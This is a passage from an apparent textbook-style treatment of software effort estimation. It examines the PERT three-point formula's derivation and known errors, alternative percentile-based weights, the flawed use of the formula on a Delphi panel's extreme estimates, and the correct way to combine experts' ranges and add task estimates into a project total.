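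(*t* − low)^(*p* − 1) × (high − *t*)^(*q* − 1).

When *p* and *q* are both greater than 1, the curve has a single peak and falls to zero at both limits. It has these properties:

- most likely value = low + (high − low) × (*p* − 1) / (*p* + *q* − 2)
- mean = low + (high − low) × *p* / (*p* + *q*)
- standard deviation = (high − low) × √(*pq* / ((*p* + *q*)² × (*p* + *q* + 1)))

The developer's three values fix the two limits and the peak, but many beta curves share them. Something else has to settle the sum *p* + *q*. Setting it to 6 produces the PERT formula:

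1. With *p* + *q* = 6, the expression for the most likely value becomes most likely = low + (high − low) × (*p* − 1) / 4.
2. Solving for *p* gives *p* = 1 + 4 × (most likely − low) / (high − low).
3. The mean is low + (high − low) × *p* / 6. Inserting *p* gives low + (high − low) / 6 + 4 × (most likely − low) / 6.
4. Collecting the terms gives (low + 4 × most likely + high) / 6.

For the 4-6-20 task, *p* is 1.5 and *q* is 4.5, so the mean is 4 + 16 × 1.5 / 6 = 8 days. The weighted formula gives the exact mean wherever the most likely value falls, as long as *p* + *q* = 6.

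The same steps work for any other sum. *Advanced Scheduling Techniques*, a textbook chapter, gives the general result, which in terms of *p* and *q* is

mean = (low + (*p* + *q* − 2) × most likely + high) / (*p* + *q*).

The weight on the most likely value is therefore *p* + *q* − 2. A larger sum means a narrower peak, which brings the mean closer to the most likely value:

| *p* + *q* | Weight on the most likely value | Mean for the 4-6-20 task, days |
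|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 18 | 6.6 |

A manager cannot tell which row is right from the numbers 4, 6 and 20 alone. A developer who has done the task many times and nearly always finishes in about 6 days could give the same three values as one who is guessing.

The formula for the standard deviation doesn't follow from the same assumption. When *p* + *q* = 6, the standard deviation is (high − low) × √(*pq* / 252). This equals one sixth of the range only when *pq* = 7, which requires one parameter to be 3 − √2 (about 1.59) and the other 3 + √2 (about 4.41). In the symmetric case, *p* and *q* are both 3, and the standard deviation is 0.189 of the range instead of 0.167. For the 4-6-20 task, *pq* is 6.75 and the standard deviation is 2.62 days, close to the 2.67 that the PERT formula gives.

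Frank Grubbs, a statistician at a US Army research laboratory, looked for the beta curves on which both PERT formulas are exactly right and found only three (*Attempts to Validate Certain PERT Statistics or "Picking on PERT"*, 1962). Two are the lopsided curves with *pq* = 7. The third is symmetric, with *p* and *q* both equal to 4, and any equal weights for the two ends give its correct mean. For both formulas to be exactly right on a task with limits of 4 and 20 days, the most likely value would have to be 6.3, 12 or 17.7 days.

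On the curve with *p* = 1.5 and *q* = 4.5, the task has a 26% chance of finishing within the most likely time of 6 days and a 56% chance of finishing within the weighted estimate of 8 days. The median is about 7.5 days.

### How the designers arrived at a weight of 4

The Navy team started from the standard deviation, not from *p* + *q* = 6, because statisticians often estimate the standard deviation of a single-peaked distribution as roughly one sixth of its range. Together with the two limits and the peak, this estimate determines a single beta curve.

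Finding the mean of that curve meant solving a cubic equation for each activity, and a programme might have thousands of activities. The team therefore worked out the exact mean for five positions of the most likely value, noticed that the results lay close to a straight line, and used the line instead. The table shows the team's figures converted to a task with limits of 4 and 20 days.

| Most likely value, days | Exact mean, days | PERT formula, days |
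|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.28 | 6.67 |
| 6 | 8.06 | 8.00 |
| 8 | 9.16 | 9.33 |
| 10 | 10.52 | 10.67 |
| 12 | 12.00 | 12.00 |

For the 4-6-20 task, the shortcut introduces an error of 0.06 days, or about half an hour of an eight-hour day. The largest error in the table is 0.6 days, which occurs when the most likely value equals the low value.

The shortcut was accurate, but the team wrote that it had chosen the beta distribution itself by intuition, because it had no data. It also considered moving the most likely value a quarter, a half or a tenth of the way to the midpoint, but settled on one third because that seemed reasonable. It planned to make this fraction adjustable in its computer program, and to reconsider it once it could compare estimates with actual times.

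The 1959 paper by Malcolm and colleagues described activity times as following a beta distribution. Charles Clark, who co-wrote it, explained this in a letter to the journal, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time* (Clark, 1962). He acknowledged that the analytic details had confused many analysts, who kept asking where the statements about the distribution came from. According to the summary in *Judgment Estimates of the Moments of Hypothetical Performance Time Distributions* (Rodgers, 1965), Clark had no information about how activity times were distributed and did not suggest that the beta or any other distribution was appropriate. The designers needed some curve to turn three numbers into a mean and a standard deviation, and the beta was flexible enough to peak anywhere between its limits.

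The team's questions to engineers also didn't match the curve. The derivation treats the low and high values as absolute limits, but the Navy report describes the pessimistic time as one that an activity might need in about one case out of a hundred, leaving aside "acts of God" such as wrecks and unusual strikes. An engineer who followed the instructions was therefore giving roughly a 99th percentile instead of the maximum that the derivation assumes.

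### How large the errors can be

In *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964), MacCrimmon and Ryavec separated three sources of error for a single activity: the choice of the beta distribution, the approximate formulas for its mean and standard deviation, and mistakes in the three values.

The choice of curve can cause a very large error. Suppose a manager is certain that a task takes between 4 and 20 days and that the probability peaks at 6, but knows nothing else about the curve's shape. The probability might be spread almost evenly from 6 to 20 days, which gives a mean of nearly 13. Or almost all of it might be spread evenly between 4 and 6 days, with a tiny chance of anything longer, which gives a mean of just over 5. The PERT estimate of 8 days could be too low by nearly 5 days, about 31% of the range, or too high by nearly 3. If the most likely value is at one of the limits,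 the error can reach one third of the range.

Few real tasks will look like either of those extremes. In *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, Keefer and Bodily (1983) tested the formula on more ordinary shapes, using 78 beta distributions with shape parameters from 2 to 60. They gave every formula they tested exact inputs and compared its result with the true mean. The PERT formula missed the mean by 41.7% on average and by 451% in the worst case. Its average error for the variance was 549%.

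The way Keefer and Bodily applied the formula makes it look worse than it would be in practice. The worst case is the curve with *p* = 2 and *q* = 60. On a range from 4 to 20 days, it peaks at 4.3 days and has a mean of 4.5, and 99 tasks in 100 finish within 5.7 days. The formula gives 6.8 days because it assigns a sixth of the weight to 20 days, an outcome that practically never happens. (The 451% is for a range that starts at zero, where the same absolute error is larger relative to the mean.) No developer experienced with such a task would give 20 as the high value. Under the Navy's one-in-a-hundred definition, a developer would answer about 5.7, and the formula would give the correct mean of 4.5 days.

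The test shows that a formula based on absolute limits is fragile. The limits of a curve are a poor guide to where most of its probability lies, and nobody can observe them. Grubbs warned that estimating the end points is risky even for a known sample.

### Dividing by something other than six

How the low and high values are defined affects the standard deviation more than the mean. Rodgers compared how many standard deviations lie between matching points at the two ends of several kinds of curve. Between absolute limits, the number depends heavily on the curve's shape. It is 3.46 for a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely, between 4.24 and 4.90 for triangular distributions, and 6 for the beta curves that PERT assumes. It is infinite for the normal curve, which has no limits.

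The shape of the curve matters much less when the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead of between the extremes. That range spans 3.1 to 3.35 standard deviations on uniform, triangular, beta and normal curves. A manager who asks for those percentiles can therefore estimate the standard deviation by dividing the range by 3.2, without knowing which curve is right. The table applies Rodgers's results to a range of 16 days.

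| What 4 and 20 mean | Standard deviations between them | Standard deviation, days |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limits, on PERT's beta curve | 6 | 2.7 |
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 3.4 to 4.6 | 3.4 to 4.7 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | About 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | About 2.7 | 5.9 |

Even under the Navy's definition of the pessimistic time, dividing by six gives too small a standard deviation. If the developer's 4 and 20 are really 10th and 90th percentiles, the PERT formula gives less than half the true standard deviation.

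Rodgers then tested whether people find percentiles easier to judge than limits. He recruited 25 people who had used PERT, 25 with a background in statistics, and 50 with neither. Each person received lists of past times for three small jobs, two of which ran in parallel before the third began. They then estimated the mean, the most likely value, the limits, and the 5% and 10% points at each end for the time to finish all three. Rodgers had drawn the past times from known distributions, so he could calculate the true mean (17.2) and variance (5.3).

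His choice of end values for the PERT formula made no difference to the mean, but it greatly affected the variance. About 80% of the results for the mean fell between 16 and 18. The limits gave an average variance of 2.5, less than half of the true value, while the 5% points, with the range divided by 3.2, gave 4.3. The corresponding standard deviations are about 1.6 and 2.1, against a true value of 2.3. The 10% points did significantly worse than the 5% points. People had evidently placed their "limits" well inside the real ones, and dividing that range by six made the result smaller still.

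*Judgment Estimates of the Moments of Pert Type Distributions* (1968), which Rodgers wrote with Joseph Moder, made the case for the 5th and 95th percentiles to a wider audience. It claims only "some" experimental evidence that people can judge these percentiles more accurately. That is fair, because the subjects had written records in front of them, and the earlier studies of software developers found that unaided 90% ranges are usually too narrow as well.

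Moder and Rodgers also reported that estimating the mean directly gave a slightly biased result, while deriving it from the three values gave an unbiased one. In Rodgers's thesis, the direct estimates averaged about 18, nearly one unit too high. This weakens the case for a fix Donaldson suggested in *The Estimation of the Mean and Variance of a "PERT" Activity Time* (1965), in which the estimator gives the mean in place of one of the usual values.

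### Weights for percentiles

Rodgers kept the weights of 1, 4 and 1 for the mean when he replaced the limits with percentiles. According to *Advanced Scheduling Techniques*, using percentiles this way is common practice. But the 5th and 95th percentiles lie closer to the middle than the limits do, so the end values need more weight.

Perry and Greig, in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT and Decision Analysis* (1975), saw no reason to expect a beta distribution in the first place, and looked for formulas that work whatever the shape. Theirs for the mean is

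(5th percentile + 0.95 × most likely + 95th percentile) / 2.95.

The most likely value now has slightly less weight than either end value, instead of four times as much. If 4 and 20 are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the result is (4 + 0.95 × 6 + 20) / 2.95 = 10.1 days.

Two other formulas use the median in place of the most likely value. One multiplies the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles by 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185, and comes from work by the statisticians Pearson and Tukey. The other, attributed to Swanson, multiplies the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the developer's 6 is a median and 4 and 20 are the 10th and 90th percentiles, Swanson's weights give

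0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.6 days.

The calculation in effect replaces the whole curve with three outcomes: a 30% chance of 4 days, a 40% chance of 6 and a 30% chance of 20. The mean of their squares is 0.3 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 + 0.3 × 400 = 139.2. Subtracting the square of the mean, 9.6², leaves a variance of 47.04, so the standard deviation is 6.9 days.

Many risk-analysis programs instead use a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from the low value to the most likely one, then falls in another to the high value. Its mean is the unweighted average of the three values, (4 + 6 + 20) / 3 = 10 days. Van Dorp and Kotz show that this mean gives the most likely value no more weight than either limit, and that the triangular distribution's standard deviation is always larger than PERT's. For this task, the triangular standard deviation is 3.6 days.

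Keefer and Bodily put all these formulas through their test of 78 beta distributions:

| Weights | Values they need | 4-6-20 task, days | Average error in the mean | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 (PERT) | Limits and most likely | 8.0 | 41.7% | 451% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (triangular) | Limits and most likely | 10.0 | 95.5% | 951% |
| 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 | 5th and 95th percentiles, most likely | 8.0 | 6.1% | 23.6% |
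| 0.339, 0.322, 0.339 (Perry and Greig) | 5th and 95th percentiles, most likely | 10.1 | 0.37% | 2.05% |
| 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | 10th and 90th percentiles, most likely | 11.0 | 0.14% | 0.74% |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 (Swanson) | 10th and 90th percentiles, median | 9.6 | 0.05% | 0.33% |
| 0.185, 0.63, 0.185 (Pearson and Tukey) | 5th and 95th percentiles, median | 8.2 | 0.02% | 0.07% |

Replacing the limits with percentiles accounts for most of the improvement, cutting PERT's average error from 41.7% to 6.1% with the same weights. When both formulas use true limits, the triangular formula is less accurate than PERT's because it gives the unlikely extremes twice as much weight. Its 10-day estimate for this task is therefore no more reliable than PERT's 8-day estimate.

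The results in the third column don't show which formula is best, because the numbers 4, 6 and 20 mean something different in each row, so each row describes a different task. If 20 days is a 90th percentile, the developer expects one task in ten to take longer, so the mean ought to be higher than if 20 days is an absolute limit.

For the same reason, a manager can't use the most likely value where a formula calls for a median, which is higher on a curve like developer B's. If the median for the 4-6-20 task is 7 days, Swanson's weights give 10 days, instead of the 9.6 they give with the most likely value of 6. Keefer and Bodily prefer the median because an estimator can check it by asking whether the task is as likely to take more time as less.

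The formulas Keefer and Bodily favour work well for smooth curves with one peak and moderate skew, but they advise against any three-point formula when the curve looks highly skewed. They tested this on lognormal distributions. For the curve that described developer B's expectations for the library task, where the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.4, Swanson's weights give a mean that is off by only 0.25%. When that standard deviation is 1.5, the weights underestimate the mean by 19%.

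The 4-6-20 task is one of the harder cases because its high value is seven times as far from the middle value as its low value is. A lognormal curve that starts at 3.7 days and has 4, 6 and 20 as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles has a mean of 11.1 days, not 9.6. A task with such lopsided estimates usually contains a specific risk, such as a supplier's software that may not work. The developer can estimate the task with and without that problem and give the problem its own probability, which is easier to discuss than the tail of a curve.

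In *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* (1993), Keefer and Verdini recommended similar replacements for the PERT formulas in project planning. They described the replacements as "several orders of magnitude more accurate" than the PERT formulas on beta distributions, provided that the estimator supplies accurate data for every method.

### Do errors in the three values matter more?

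Defenders of the old formula rely on that proviso. They argue that more precise weights are pointless if the developer's 4, 6 and 20 are themselves rough guesses.

Ellwein concluded in his thesis that the three values were probably the largest source of error, at least in research projects. He took his error limits from MacCrimmon and Ryavec, who had based them on experience with PERT. They assumed that the low value might be up to 20% too low or 10% too high, the most likely value up to 10% too low or too high, and the high value up to 10% too low or 20% too high. When the true high value is three times the low one, the worst combination of these errors moves the weighted estimate by 9% to 16% of the range, while the Navy's straight-line shortcut moves it by only about 1%.

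This settles the argument about the shortcut, and nobody needs to solve the cubic equation. But Ellwein compared the input errors only with the smallest of the formula's faults, not with the effect of choosing different weights. The 4-6-20 task allows that comparison. With the same error limits, its low value ranges from 3.2 to 4.4 days, its middle value from 5.4 to 6.6 and its high value from 18 to 24.

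| Weights | Result with 4, 6 and 20 | Lowest result with input errors | Highest result with input errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | 8.0 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Pearson and Tukey | 8.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Swanson | 9.6 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Triangular | 10.0 | 8.9 | 11.7 |
| Perry and Greig | 10.1 | 8.9 | 11.8 |

The input errors change the PERT result by at most 1.1 days. If 4 and 20 are the 5th and 95th percentiles and 6 is the most likely value, using PERT's weights instead of Perry and Greig's lowers the result by 2.1 days. On these assumptions, the defence fails for a lopsided task, because the wrong weights cause a larger error than the worst plausible inputs.

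When a task's three values are nearly symmetric, the formulas give nearly the same result. For values of 10, 12 and 14 days, every formula in the table gives 12. This explains why Rodgers found no difference between the methods in estimating the mean, and why the Nike-Zeus engineers gained so little from weighting. Cottrell reached a similar result in *Simplified Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT)* (1999). He dropped the low value and assumed a normal curve, which makes the most likely value the mean. On 12 project networks, his results were close to those of ordinary PERT, but the errors for single activities exceeded 10% once the curve was noticeably skewed.

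The assumed input errors are also too small for software. Developer B's unaided high value was 180 hours, while the record of past errors gave 434. If the 4-6-20 developer's high value is too low by the same ratio, the true value is more than 40 days. Replacing 20 with 40 raises the PERT estimate from 8 to 11.3 days, a bigger change than any other set of weights in the table would make. The defenders are right in this respect, and a manager with a spare hour should spend it checking the high value against past tasks.

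The weights are still worth correcting when the inputs are poor, because a high value that is too low and a weight that is too small both reduce the estimate. With 40 as the 95th percentile, Perry and Greig's weights give 16.8 days, more than twice the original 8. Teams can correct the weights without new records, but correcting the high value takes records that many teams don't have.

Heavier weights on the end values make the estimate more sensitive to errors in them. Each day of error in the high value changes the PERT estimate by 0.17 days and Perry and Greig's by 0.34. A developer who inflates the high value to be safe therefore raises Perry and Greig's estimate twice as much as the PERT estimate.

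Practitioners still disagree about whether to use the formula. In January 2026, Paul Giammalvo urged readers of PM World Journal to stop using it, arguing that no results show it works. Smith (2026), in *In Defense of PERT-PLUS*, replied that the formula is only a weighted average and blamed people who schedule work by it as if it were safe. Smith recommends adding two standard deviations, which he says raises the chance of finishing on time from 50% to 95%, but he concedes that nobody has yet proved this in practice.

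For the 4-6-20 task, Smith's rule gives 8 + 2 × 2.67 = 13.3 days. On PERT's beta curve, the chance of finishing by then is 96%, so the rule works if the task can't take more than 20 days. If 20 days is the 90th percentile, the task has a 10% chance of taking longer, and the chance of finishing within 13.3 days must be below 90%.

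## Using the formula on a panel's lowest, average and highest figures

Hari and colleagues' panel formula appears to use the lowest, average and highest of several people's most likely estimates, instead of one person's estimates for good, normal and bad outcomes.

### What the handbooks describe

The handbooks and teaching texts that cover both the panel and the formula treat them as separate methods and give no reason for using the formula this way. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), for a widely used software testing certificate, lists Wideband Delphi and three-point estimation one after the other. In three-point estimation, "the experts" provide an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic value. The syllabus doesn't specify whether each expert provides all three, so a reader could easily take the lowest and highest figures from different people.

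The University of Edinburgh's *CS2 Software Engineering note 5* (2002) also separates Delphi from the method that uses smallest and largest values to estimate how many components of each type a system will need. The usual way to combine the estimates from a Delphi panel's last round, as Arnuphaptrairong describes, is to take their mean or median.

The division by six does have a published reason, but it doesn't apply to a panel's extremes. QSM's *Familiar Metric Management*, from the estimation firm Quantitative Software Management, tells the team to set the low and high values so that the result has a 99% chance of falling between them. QSM treats this range as six standard deviations wide. (On a normal curve, six standard deviations cover 99.7%, and a 99% range is about 5.2 wide.)

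A panel's lowest and highest figures are not chosen to cover 99% of outcomes. Even under the generous assumption that the actual effort behaves like one more expert's estimate, the chance that it falls between the lowest and highest of *n* estimates is (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1). That is 67% for five experts, and reaching 99% would take 199 experts.

The closest to a justification is Wiegers's remark in Dr. Dobb's that each estimate has some probability of coming true, so "a set of estimates forms a probability distribution". But this is a distribution of opinions. If five developers all estimate 10 days, and each fears that the task could take 30, their estimates have no spread although the outcome is very uncertain. Wiegers doesn't apply the PERT formula to the set. He refers readers to computer simulation and to a method by the software engineer Watts Humphrey for combining estimates with their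 uncertainties.

### How the formula weights each expert

The average already includes the lowest and highest figures, so the formula counts them twice. In a panel of *n* experts, each person has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, which the formula multiplies by 4/6. It then adds another 1/6 for each of the two extremes:

- weight of the lowest and of the highest estimate = 1/6 + 2/(3*n*)
- weight of every other estimate = 2/(3*n*)

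With five experts, the formula gives the lowest and highest estimates a weight of 0.30 each and the other three 0.13 each. A trimmed mean instead drops the extremes and averages the remaining estimates. The table compares the weights and applies them to the library panel's first-round estimates of 300, 420, 450, 600 and 1,100 hours.

| Method | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest | Result, hours |
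|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel version of the formula | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 616 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 574 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 490 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 450 |

The imbalance grows with the size of the panel. The lowest and highest estimates each count 2.25 times as much as any of the others in a panel of five, and six times as much in a panel of 20.

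The result lies one third of the way from the average to the midpoint between the extremes. Here the average is 574 hours and the midpoint is 700, so the formula adds 42 hours, a third of the difference. PERT adjusts one person's most likely value in the same way. A panel's average needs a similar correction if its members gave most likely values for a task that could badly overrun. The size of that correction depends on how skewed the task's possible hours are, which the spread of the panel's estimates doesn't measure.

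The formula's odd weights make little difference unless one estimate is far from the rest. If the experts' errors are independent and normally distributed, the variance of the result with five experts is only about 3% larger than that of the mean. In the library panel's second round, the estimates ran from 580 to 940 hours, and the formula gives 747 hours compared with a mean of 740.

### When a pull towards the highest figure helps

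The case for leaning upwards is that effort can overrun by far more than it can underrun, and panels tend to estimate too low. In *Using Expert Opinion in Grassroots Cost Estimation*, Taber and Port describe records of estimated and actual effort that a team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory has kept since 2010. They think the distribution looks exponential, with a long tail on the high side.

*Group Judgment Technology*, Dalkey and Shure's plan for further research on Delphi, reports that people generally underestimate uncertain numbers. In earlier experiments, using the 63rd percentile of a group's answers instead of the median reduced the error by about 30% on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. Dalkey and Shure were still looking for a theory to explain this figure, and the experiments did not concern software.

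Using the 63rd percentile raises the group's answer by a rule that had worked on many earlier questions. It also doesn't depend on how high the highest answer is. For the library panel, it falls between the third and fourth estimates, 450 and 600 hours, whether the highest is 1,100 or 11,000. The panel version of the formula depends heavily on the highest estimate. If the database specialist types 11,000 by mistake, the formula gives 3,586 hours and the mean is 2,554, while the median is still 450.

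In the library session, the formula moved the estimate in the right direction, but it added only 42 hours to the mean, whereas discussing the forgotten data migration added 166 hours. The formula would have added the same 42 hours if the specialist had instead misread the specification.

The formula can also give a figure below the mean. In team B of the experiment at the Norwegian web company, the four private estimates were 585, 1,140, 1,550 and 1,820 hours. Their mean is 1,274, but the lowest estimate is further from it than the highest, so the formula gives 1,250, even further below the 2,365 hours the project took. A correction for optimism should not lower the estimate because one panel member is more optimistic than the rest.

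An estimator who wants a larger budget can also exploit the weights by exaggerating. In a panel of five, raising the highest estimate by 100 hours raises the formula's result by 30 hours, but raises the mean by only 20 and leaves the median unchanged.

### Why the panel's range divided by six doesn't measure uncertainty

A team that uses the panel version may also calculate (highest − lowest) / 6 and call it a standard deviation. This number depends partly on how many people the moderator invited. Suppose that individual estimates follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 100 hours and that the experts' errors are independent. A larger panel is then more likely to include someone with an unusual view, even though its average becomes more reliable:

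| Experts | Expected range, hours | Range divided by six | True standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 169 | 28 | 58 |
| 5 | 233 | 39 | 45 |
| 10 | 308 | 51 | 32 |
| 20 | 373 | 62 | 22 |

A manager might want to know the uncertainty of the average or the spread of individual estimates, but the third column measures neither. It rises while the uncertainty falls, and it is well below the 100-hour spread, which it would reach only with a panel of roughly 450 people.

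Real estimates from the 20 professionals at the web company show the effect of panel size. The table shows the panel version of the formula applied to the private estimates that Moløkken-Østvold reports, first for each team and then for all 20 people together (lowest 220, average 1,088, highest 2,286).

| Panel | Result of the formula, hours | Range divided by six | Shortfall against 2,365 hours |
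|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1,180 | 90 | 1,185 |
| Team B | 1,250 | 206 | 1,115 |
| Team C | 950 | 272 | 1,415 |
| Team D | 700 | 61 | 1,665 |
| Team E | 1,476 | 231 | 889 |
| All 20 people | 1,143 | 344 | 1,222 |

The "standard deviation" averages 172 hours across the five teams. Putting the same people into one panel doubles it to 344 hours, although nobody's estimate has changed and the project is no riskier.

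Team D's members agreed most closely and had the largest shortfall, with a result 27 of their own "standard deviations" too low. The result for all 20 people was 3.6 "standard deviations" too low. On a normal curve, an overrun that large would happen about once in 5,000 projects.

Jørgensen and Moløkken interviewed the project's leader and concluded that the events of the project were not exceptional. The company itself had estimated 1,240 hours, so its planners were about as optimistic as the participants. Because all 20 estimates were too low, their range couldn't reveal the error, and no choice of weights could have corrected it.

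When panelists change their estimates just to conform, the formula's "standard deviation" shrinks but the error in the estimate does not. In the library panel's first round, the "standard deviation", which is the range divided by six, was 133 hours. If everyone had then moved halfway to the average just to be agreeable, the average would have stayed at 574 hours and the "standard deviation" would have halved to 67. In the real second round, the panel had good reasons for its changes, and the figure was 60 hours. These results are so close that a manager who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the panelists had good reasons to change their estimates or were just being agreeable.

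Dalkey and Shure report that groups whose answers were more widely spread tended to be less accurate, so a manager can use the spread to decide which tasks need another look. To convert the spread into a standard deviation in hours, the manager would need records of the size of the errors made by panels of the same size at the same stage of the procedure.

### Three values from each expert

A panel can use the PERT formula soundly if every expert gives a low, a most likely and a high value. Lawrence Putnam, of Quantitative Software Management, described one way to do this in a 1978 conference paper, *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate*. Three or four team members gave all three values, in lines of code, for each function of a planned system. Putnam averaged the low, most likely and high values separately before applying the formula. He called this "in effect a Delphi polling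 of experts", although he mentioned no repeated rounds.

In *Software Costing and Life Cycle Control*, Putnam attributes the same figures to about 15 designers and reports that engineers were comfortable giving ranges because a single number would almost always be wrong.

Putnam's method gives the right average, but its standard deviation leaves out disagreement between the experts. Suppose one expert gives 4, 5 and 6 days for a task, and another gives 14, 15 and 16. The averages are 9, 10 and 11, so the formula gives 10 days with a standard deviation of 0.33. This small standard deviation makes the estimate look very certain, even though the experts differ by 10 days.

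The remedy is to calculate the uncertainty within each expert's range and the disagreement between experts, and add them:

1. Calculate each expert's weighted estimate and standard deviation with the PERT formula.
2. Average the weighted estimates. This is the panel's estimate.
3. Square each standard deviation to get a variance, and average the variances. This is the variance within experts.
4. Subtract the panel's estimate from each weighted estimate, square the differences and average them. This is the variance between experts.
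5. Add the two variances and take the square root.

Take three experts who estimate the same task in days:

| Expert | Low | Most likely | High | Weighted estimate | Variance within | Squared difference from 9.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 8.00 | 7.11 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 8.67 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 11.00 | 2.78 | 3.16 |
| Average | 5.67 | 8 | 17.67 | 9.22 | 4.22 | 1.65 |

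The total variance is 5.88 (4.22 + 1.65, added before rounding), so the panel's estimate is about 9.2 days with a standard deviation of 2.4 days.

The calculation adds the two variances because it treats each expert as equally likely to be right. This is equivalent to picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's curve. The outcome can differ from 9.2 days because the task goes better or worse than that expert's average, or because that expert's average differs from the panel's. It would be a mistake to divide the variance within experts by three, because getting three opinions on a task that will be done only once doesn't make the task more predictable.

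The other ways of combining these experts give quite different results:

| Method | Estimate, days | Standard deviation, days |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, average and highest of the most likely values | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| Putnam's averages | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Lowest low, average most likely, highest high | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Variance within plus variance between | 9.2 | 2.4 |

The panel version starts from 6, 8 and 10 days, which are symmetrical, so it makes no upward correction, even though each expert thinks the task could overrun by much more than it could underrun. The third row is close to the last one in this case, but its range widens as the panel grows, as the range of single estimates does.

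If the experts' low and high values are 5th and 95th percentiles, step 1 should use the weights for percentiles and divide the range between those values by 3.2 to get the standard deviation. The same nine numbers then give an estimate of 10.5 days with a standard deviation of 4.0 days.

Dalkey and Shure provide some experimental support for combining whole ranges. When people gave a probability distribution for each answer, the sum of their distributions scored better than the distribution of their single estimates. A group scored higher when it placed more probability near the true value.

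The 20 professionals' minimums and maximums, which Jørgensen and Moløkken published in full, allow a test on a real project, though only one:

| Method | Estimate, hours | Standard deviation, hours | Distance to 2,365 hours, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel version of the formula | 1,143 | 344 | 3.6 |
| Within plus between, with the ranges read as absolute limits | 1,111 | 569 | 2.2 |
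| Within plus between, with the ranges read as 5th and 95th percentiles | 1,134 | 651 | 1.9 |

The researchers had asked for 90% ranges, so the last row is the appropriate one. The sounder method reflects the risk better. On a normal curve, it raises the calculated chance of an overrun this large from one in 5,000 to about one in 34. Its estimate is no closer to the actual effort, because it averages the same optimistic opinions.

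The manager's best response also probably depends on which of the two variances is larger. In the second row, disagreement between the professionals accounts for 91% of the total variance. They had apparently pictured different amounts of work, so they needed to compare task lists. For the three experts above, 72% of the variance lies within their own ranges. More discussion may not reduce that part much, and the manager would do better to try out the risky work or hold time in reserve.

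If the experts gave only single figures and nobody can ask them again, the manager should leave the standard deviation blank.

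## Adding the tasks into a project total

A customer pays for a whole project, so the estimator has to add up the task estimates. Suppose a project has 20 tasks, each with the values from the earlier example: a low of 4 days, a most likely value of 6 and a high of 20. The most likely values add up to 120 days, and the weighted estimates of 8 days each add up to 160. If the three values are right, 160 days is the better forecast, though a cautious manager will budget for more.

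### Only means add up

The mean of the project total equals the sum of the task means, whatever the shape of the tasks' distributions. The same isn't true of most likely values, because these distributions are lopsided and a few long overruns outweigh the early finishes.

In *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, Jørgensen gives the example of ten tasks that each have a most likely effort of 15 hours and a mean of 20. The most likely values add up to 150 hours, but the project has a 99% chance of taking longer. It has an 80% chance of exceeding 180 hours, roughly the sum of the medians.

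Counting late tasks is misleading, as records of real software tasks show. Hill, Thomas and Allen (2000), in *Experts' estimates of task duration in software development projects*, found that experts had overestimated most tasks, yet the average error was an underestimate of about 1% because a minority of long overruns cancelled out all the early finishes.

Few companies seem to allow for this. Jørgensen paid 44 small and medium-sized software companies for estimates and examined how they reached their totals. Thirty-two added one figure per task, which they either left undefined or called "most likely". Six used three values, but only two of those calculated means before adding. The other four added the minimums, the most likely values and the maximums separately.

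Jørgensen calculated from the records of 42 small and medium-sized projects that a client who adds up most likely values for a portfolio of such projects should expect to overrun by 42%. The figure for 440 small agile tasks was 16%. Both figures assume that the recorded estimates were most likely values, which is uncertain. In a survey that Jørgensen reports in *The world is probabilistic and skewed*, only 27% of software professionals said that the estimates they had just given meant the most likely effort, while 37% said they meant the effort if almost nothing went wrong. A manager should therefore ask estimators what their estimates mean before adding them.

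Adding the tasks' low and high values doesn't give the project's low and high values either. The 20 high values come to 400 days, but the project would take that long only if every task went as badly as possible. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, found that experienced professionals gave totals inconsistent with their own task estimates, largely because they added figures that can't validly be added. Adding the limits produced far too wide a range. Since developers' ranges for single tasks are usually too narrow, a summed range contains two opposite errors of unknown size.

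### Adding the variances

To find the uncertainty of the total, the manager adds variances instead of standard deviations, because some tasks will finish early while others run late. If the tasks are independent, the calculation is:

1. Square each task's standard deviation: 2.67² = 7.11.
2. Add the results: 20 × 7.11 = 142.2.
3. Take the square root: √142.2 = 11.9 days.

Adding the standard deviations would have given 53 days.

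The total of many independent tasks roughly follows a normal curve, even if each task's curve is lopsided. On a normal curve, 90% of outcomes lie below the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. A budget of 160 + 1.28 × 11.9 = 175 days therefore has a 90% chance of being enough. The chance of finishing within 120 days is about one in 2,500.

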